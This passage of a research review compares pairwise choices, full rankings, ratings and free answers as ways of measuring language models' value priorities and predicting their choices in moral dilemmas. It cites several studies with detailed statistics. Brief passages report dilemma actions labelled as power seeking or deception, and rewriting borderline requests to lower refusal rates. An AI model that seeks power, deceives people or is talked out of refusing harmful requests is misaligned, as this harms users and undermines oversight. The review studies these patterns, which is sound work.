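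Predicting a model's choices better than a coin flip is too easy a test. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that the leading models of the time all ranked privacy first or second among 16 values, and all put creativity, adaptability and learning near the bottom. An ordering taken from one company's model would therefore predict many choices by another's. A format has measured something specific to a model only if it predicts that model's choices better than the average ordering of other models does.

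Even a good ranking of values may predict choices only moderately well. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to GPT-4o's average win rates in the 1,079 dilemmas discussed earlier implies that always predicting the higher-ranked foundation would be right about two-thirds of the time in new dilemmas of the same kind. The ranking from the six-option menu differs from the model's only in putting fairness above care. Using it instead would lower accuracy from 60% to 40% in dilemmas between care and fairness, but by only 1.3 percentage points on average across all 15 pairs of foundations.

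The test should therefore concentrate on pairs that the two orderings rank differently, because both predict the same winner for every other pair. With 225 new dilemmas between care and fairness, an accuracy of 60% would be three standard errors above 50%. If pairs were drawn at random, it would take about 15 times as many dilemmas to get 225 between care and fairness.

### Thousands of pair questions against five lists

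Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, came closest to a full test of which format predicts better. They asked five models about 72 possible donation recipients, though the paper names neither the models nor the recipients. The models chose which of two recipients had the more positive impact on the world, five times for each of the 2,556 pairs. They also ranked 36 of the recipients in a single list, five times. The questions called for value judgments but didn't pose moral dilemmas.

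The value orderings from pairwise choices and full rankings had Spearman correlations of 0.91 to 0.92. When the same models sorted the names alphabetically, the correlation between formats was at least 0.999, so they could handle a list of 36. The lower correlation for values must come from noise or from a real effect of the format. The paper doesn't report how closely repeated runs of the same format agree, so we can't tell which.

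The researchers then asked the models for donation advice. The pairwise ordering correlated at 0.94 to 0.98 with the models' advice on choosing between two recipients, and at 0.80 to 0.91 with their advice on dividing $100,000 among 36 recipients. This difference is consistent with a format best predicting questions of its own kind, but noise may explain part of it, because the amounts were medians of only five answers.

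Some other behavior was harder to predict. The models more often refused to give advice when the recipients ranked low (correlations of 0.57 to 0.83). But when a correct answer to a reading question would supposedly earn money for a recipient, only two of the five models did better for recipients they ranked highly, and by less than one percentage point in the example the paper gives. Zhou and Ackerman likewise found that utilities that predicted 94% of held-out pair choices didn't predict the quality of written work. Their models did respond to cruder consequences, since judges preferred the work only 40.5% of the time when success would fund a plainly harmful cause.

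Slama and colleagues don't report how well the lists predicted the donation advice. Their published correlations set limits on the answer. If $r_{PL}$ is the correlation between the pairwise ordering and the lists, and $r_{PT}$ is the correlation between the pairwise ordering and the target, the lists' correlation with the target must lie within

$$r_{PL}\, r_{PT} \pm \sqrt{(1 - r_{PL}^2)(1 - r_{PT}^2)}$$

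For the model with correlations of 0.92 and 0.80, the lists' correlation with its advice could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.97, so the lists could have predicted that advice much better or much worse than the pair questions did.

A comparison would also have been unfair to the lists. The 36 recipients form 630 pairs, so the pairwise ordering drew on at least 3,150 answers about them, against five lists. If the options are equally strong and the model follows Plackett–Luce, one list of n options carries as much information about their strengths as

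$$2\left(n - 1 - \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{3} - \dots - \tfrac{1}{n}\right)$$

pair questions. That is about 7 for six options and 64 for 36. Five lists of 36 were therefore worth about 320 pair questions, a tenth of what the pairwise ordering had. Real lists may be worth less than this if each item influences the next.

### From abstract values to dilemmas

An ordering can also fail to predict choices because it ranks words such as "privacy" and "care", while the new scenarios ask about actions. Chiu and colleagues tested this with LitmusValues, which uses 16 values drawn from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI. They first asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1,200 abstract pair questions, such as which of two values is more important to uphold. They then gave the models 3,000 dilemmas, called AIRiskDilemmas, each with two possible actions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had labelled the values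 behind each action, so each choice counted as a win for the chosen action's values and a loss for the other action's values. They used Elo ratings to rank the values from these wins and losses.

The abstract ordering did not predict the concrete one. The correlations were −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude, and for both models privacy ranked 14th in the abstract and first in the dilemmas. With only 16 values, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero, but the upper limit of a 95% interval would be only about 0.4 for GPT-4o and 0.2 for Claude. Both orderings came from choices between two options, so pairwise choices between abstract values can badly fail to predict pairwise choices in concrete dilemmas.

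The way the dilemmas score values may add to the mismatch, because an action often has several values behind it and a value can rise by often appearing alongside a popular one. Still, the concrete orderings were fairly stable. Across five settings such as healthcare and education, Krippendorff's alpha (a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect) was 0.76 for Claude and 0.69 for GPT-4o. Across five wordings of the abstract questions, it was 0.55 for Claude and 0.63 for GPT-4o.

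Two other studies found weak links between general statements and particular decisions. In *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) asked models survey questions, such as how important family is, and then had them rate actions in matching situations, such as preparing a room for elderly in-laws or suggesting a care facility instead. The survey answers correlated only weakly with the ratings. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied medical diagnosis, which is not a moral task in the same sense. They inferred from each model's decisions how much worse it treated a missed illness than a false alarm, and also asked the model directly. The inferred preferences described the models' actions substantially better than the stated ones.

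Mahajan and colleagues repeated the LitmusValues comparison with 24 models and let them answer "equal" or "depends". The models gave those answers to 48% to 100% of the abstract questions. The researchers discarded those answers and ranked the values using the rest. Allowing and then discarding these answers raised the correlation for Llama-3.1-405B from about 0.2 to about 0.7, and raised it for many other models too. Among the 16 models with a published capability score, the more capable ones now tended to have higher correlations (0.58), which wasn't true when the abstract questions forced a choice.

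The researchers attribute the improvement to discarding forced answers about closely matched values. They say these answers are mostly noise, and that removing them leaves the strong preferences. That is plausible, but the wording of the questions may also have contributed. Their new abstract questions all describe two values in conflict, whereas some of the LitmusValues questions only ask which value is more important to the model. If the forced-choice baseline kept the LitmusValues wording, as the paper's description suggests, part of the improvement could come from asking questions that are closer to dilemmas.

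The correlation disappeared when the dilemmas also allowed "equal" and "depends" as answers. Few decisive choices were then left to predict, so this doesn't show that the abstract orderings had become worse predictors. A prediction test can keep the other answers by treating "depends" as a possible outcome and scoring the probability that each method gives it.

Mahajan and colleagues also tried to make the dilemma choices follow the abstract ordering by putting each model's own ranking of the 16 values in its system prompt and telling it to choose the action supported by the higher-ranked value. Ministral-3B and Gemma-3-4B then followed their rankings a little more closely, but many models, including all the Claude models, followed theirs less closely. An earlier study they cite found that such prompts improved alignment by about 23% with three values and 4% with six, so long lists may be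 hard to apply.

The correlation is an imperfect measure of how well a model follows the instruction. A low-ranked value wins whenever it supports the same action as a high-ranked one, so even a model that followed it perfectly might not reproduce the list. However, this can't easily explain why correlations fell. Counting how often each model chose the action its ranking favored would have been a more direct measure.

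### A fair contest

A good test would use concrete dilemmas with several possible actions, like the one about the security flaw, and label each action with the value it represents. The model would answer pairwise questions and write full rankings for the same dilemmas, with the same wording and reasoning setting. The researcher would then use the same rule to fit an ordering to each set of answers.

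The scenarios used to test predictions must not be close variants of those used to fit them. Chiu and colleagues wrote ten dilemmas from each of 1,040 short questions and sampled 3,000 of them, so the final set has about three dilemmas per question on average. A random split would put dilemmas from the same question on both sides. Holding out all of a question's dilemmas together avoids this.

Equal budgets are hard to define because a full ranking takes one call but more text than a single pairwise question, and with reasoning switched on, most of the tokens may go to reasoning. The fairest comparison fixes the total number of tokens and repeats the test at several budgets, since one format might do better with 1,000 tokens per dilemma and the other with 20,000.

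The choices to predict should come from a task other than pairwise choice or ranking. A researcher could ask the model to write freely about what the manager should do, and have people who don't know the predictions record which action it recommends first. Or the model could run a simulated company inbox where it can email users, publish a report or alert management, and the researcher could record what it does first. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers to questions, then used them to predict the models' choices in games. As a control, it predicted only final-round choices, where there are no later moves to plan for. The predictions were still inaccurate, most consistently about how much money the model itself earned.

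Which format predicts better can depend on the type of choice being predicted. The model described earlier ranks care, fairness and loyalty in that order half the time and in reverse the other half. Every pair splits 50–50, so a Bradley–Terry fit gives each option a one-third chance of being the model's first action. The full rankings show that care and loyalty each come first half the time and fairness never does. If the first action follows the same rankings, the log loss is 1.10 for the pairwise choices and 0.69 for the full rankings. If the target is a choice between two actions, the two formats predict equally well. A comparison should include both kinds of target, and both methods should give every option at least a small probability, because the log loss becomes infinite if the model chooses an option that was given zero probability.

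### Ratings, choices and free answers

*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) included a target of this kind. It tested 35 configurations of open-weight models on 5,144 situations from four collections, including AIRiskDilemmas. Each model rated every listed response separately, using six phrases from "not like me at all" to "very much like me", and chose between responses in pairs, with each pair shown in both orders. It also wrote a free answer without seeing any of the listed responses.

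In one situation, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about personal growth and building a support network, but in pair questions a different response won all eight of its comparisons. In its free answer, the model recommended consulting a divorce attorney and making a plan.

Ratings generally predicted choices. A prediction scored 1 when the model chose the response it had rated higher, 0 when it chose the other and 0.5 when the ratings tied. All 17 configurations with usable data beat chance (0.50) in all four collections, with a median score of about 0.70. Ten of them also met every requirement for coverage, statistical significance and consistency across collections. Those ten had a median score of 0.728, and the best, Qwen3.6 27B, reached 0.86. The other 18 configurations gave too few valid answers to use, and 14 of them were base models, which have had no training in following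 instructions.

Ties make the 73% hard to interpret. If 30% of pairs had tied ratings, for example, the ratings would have predicted the choice in 83% of the remaining pairs. The ratings and choices also concerned the same responses to the same situations, so the figure doesn't measure accuracy in new scenarios. Most importantly for this comparison, the model rated each response without seeing the others, so its ratings are not full rankings.

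To include the free answers, the researchers used automated scorers to estimate how strongly each output supported ten basic values from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. The median correlation between a model's value profiles from ratings and choices was 0.73, compared with 0.43 for ratings and free answers and 0.50 for choices and free answers.

The 0.73 correlation has a built-in advantage because ratings and choices refer to the same listed responses, so any mistake in scoring a response affects both profiles alike. Free answers must be scored separately, and the main scorer found no values in 47% of them, while another scorer found values in 97%. No configuration had enough scored answers in all four collections to meet the study's standard for comparing profiles, so these correlations are only rough guides.

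In the study's situation-by-situation results, pairwise choices and ratings predict free answers about equally well, although the gap between 0.50 and 0.43 might suggest that choices do better. These results measure how much more closely a free answer's values match the model's ratings or choices for the same situation than for a random one. Choices matched better in 10 of the 17 configurations and ratings in 7, but among the ten configurations that met every requirement in the earlier test, ratings were ahead six to four.

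Pair questions can miss a model's preferred response if it isn't listed. When the researchers offered each model its own free answer alongside a listed response, the model usually chose its own. Counting only choices that stayed the same when the order changed, the models' own answers led by a median of 79 percentage points. Models may recognize and favor their own style. But they may also have preferred an action that neither listed response offered, which no ordering of the listed responses could have predicted.

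Evidence from non-moral tasks somewhat favors pairwise comparisons over separate scores. *Correct Looks Better* ranked models on questions with known answers. When the judge was weak, pairwise comparisons recovered the accuracy ranking much better than direct evaluation did. The paper didn't test full rankings.

### Do pairwise priorities predict anything further afield?

Chiu and colleagues proposed using value orderings as an early warning of dangerous behavior. In their dilemmas, actions labelled with truthfulness were 78% less likely to involve power seeking, and actions labelled with care were 69% more likely to involve deception. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet assigned both the values and the risks, and it is unlikely to label the same action both truthful and deceptive. These figures describe which kinds of action go with each value, so they aren't predictions from an ordering.

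The test on outside data is more informative. For 28 models, the researchers compared each value's Elo rating with the model's score on HarmBench, which measures resistance to harmful requests. Models that gave more priority to privacy (a correlation of 0.51), truthfulness (0.43) or respect (0.40) tended to be safer, while those that gave more priority to sustainability (−0.55), learning (−0.49) or care (−0.48) tended to be less safe.

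Six of the 16 correlations are significant, when about one would be expected by chance. But only the one for sustainability would remain significant after correcting for 16 tests, and several of the models come from the same families, which further weakens the evidence. The correlations also compare models with one another. A company that trains its models to protect privacy may also train them to refuse harmful requests, and the ordering would then predict a model's safety without predicting what it will choose in its next dilemma.

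Hua, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings*, tested predictions separately for each language model. They used 43,960 chat requests that each set two values against each other, and a score for how strongly the model's reply expressed each value. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model to 90% of the requests and predicted which value would win in the rest. Accuracy ranged from 62.4% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 88.1% for Grok-4. Many of the 3,302 values, such as "narrative restraint", have little to do with morality, and each value appeared in only about 27 requests on average.

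Those accuracies need a better baseline than 50%, because the wording of a request can push the model towards one value, and a predictor that used only the direction of that push might do well. Still, the orderings did carry over to some extent. In simulated conversations with several turns, four models usually favored the value that their ordering put higher, especially when the two values differed greatly in strength. But rewriting borderline requests to appeal to a model's favorite values didn't make the models less likely to refuse overall.

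It is still unclear whether pairwise orderings or full rankings better predict choices in moral scenarios. The available evidence suggests that the content of the questions matters more than their format. Slama and colleagues changed the format while asking essentially the same thing, and the orderings correlated above 0.9. Chiu and colleagues kept to pairs but moved from abstract values to dilemmas, and the correlation disappeared. A researcher who wants to predict a model's choices should therefore first match the questions to the situations of interest. If only a few queries are possible, full rankings seem the better choice, because five lists came close to an ordering built from thousands of pair questions. Pair questions are safer when the choice to be predicted is itself between two actions.
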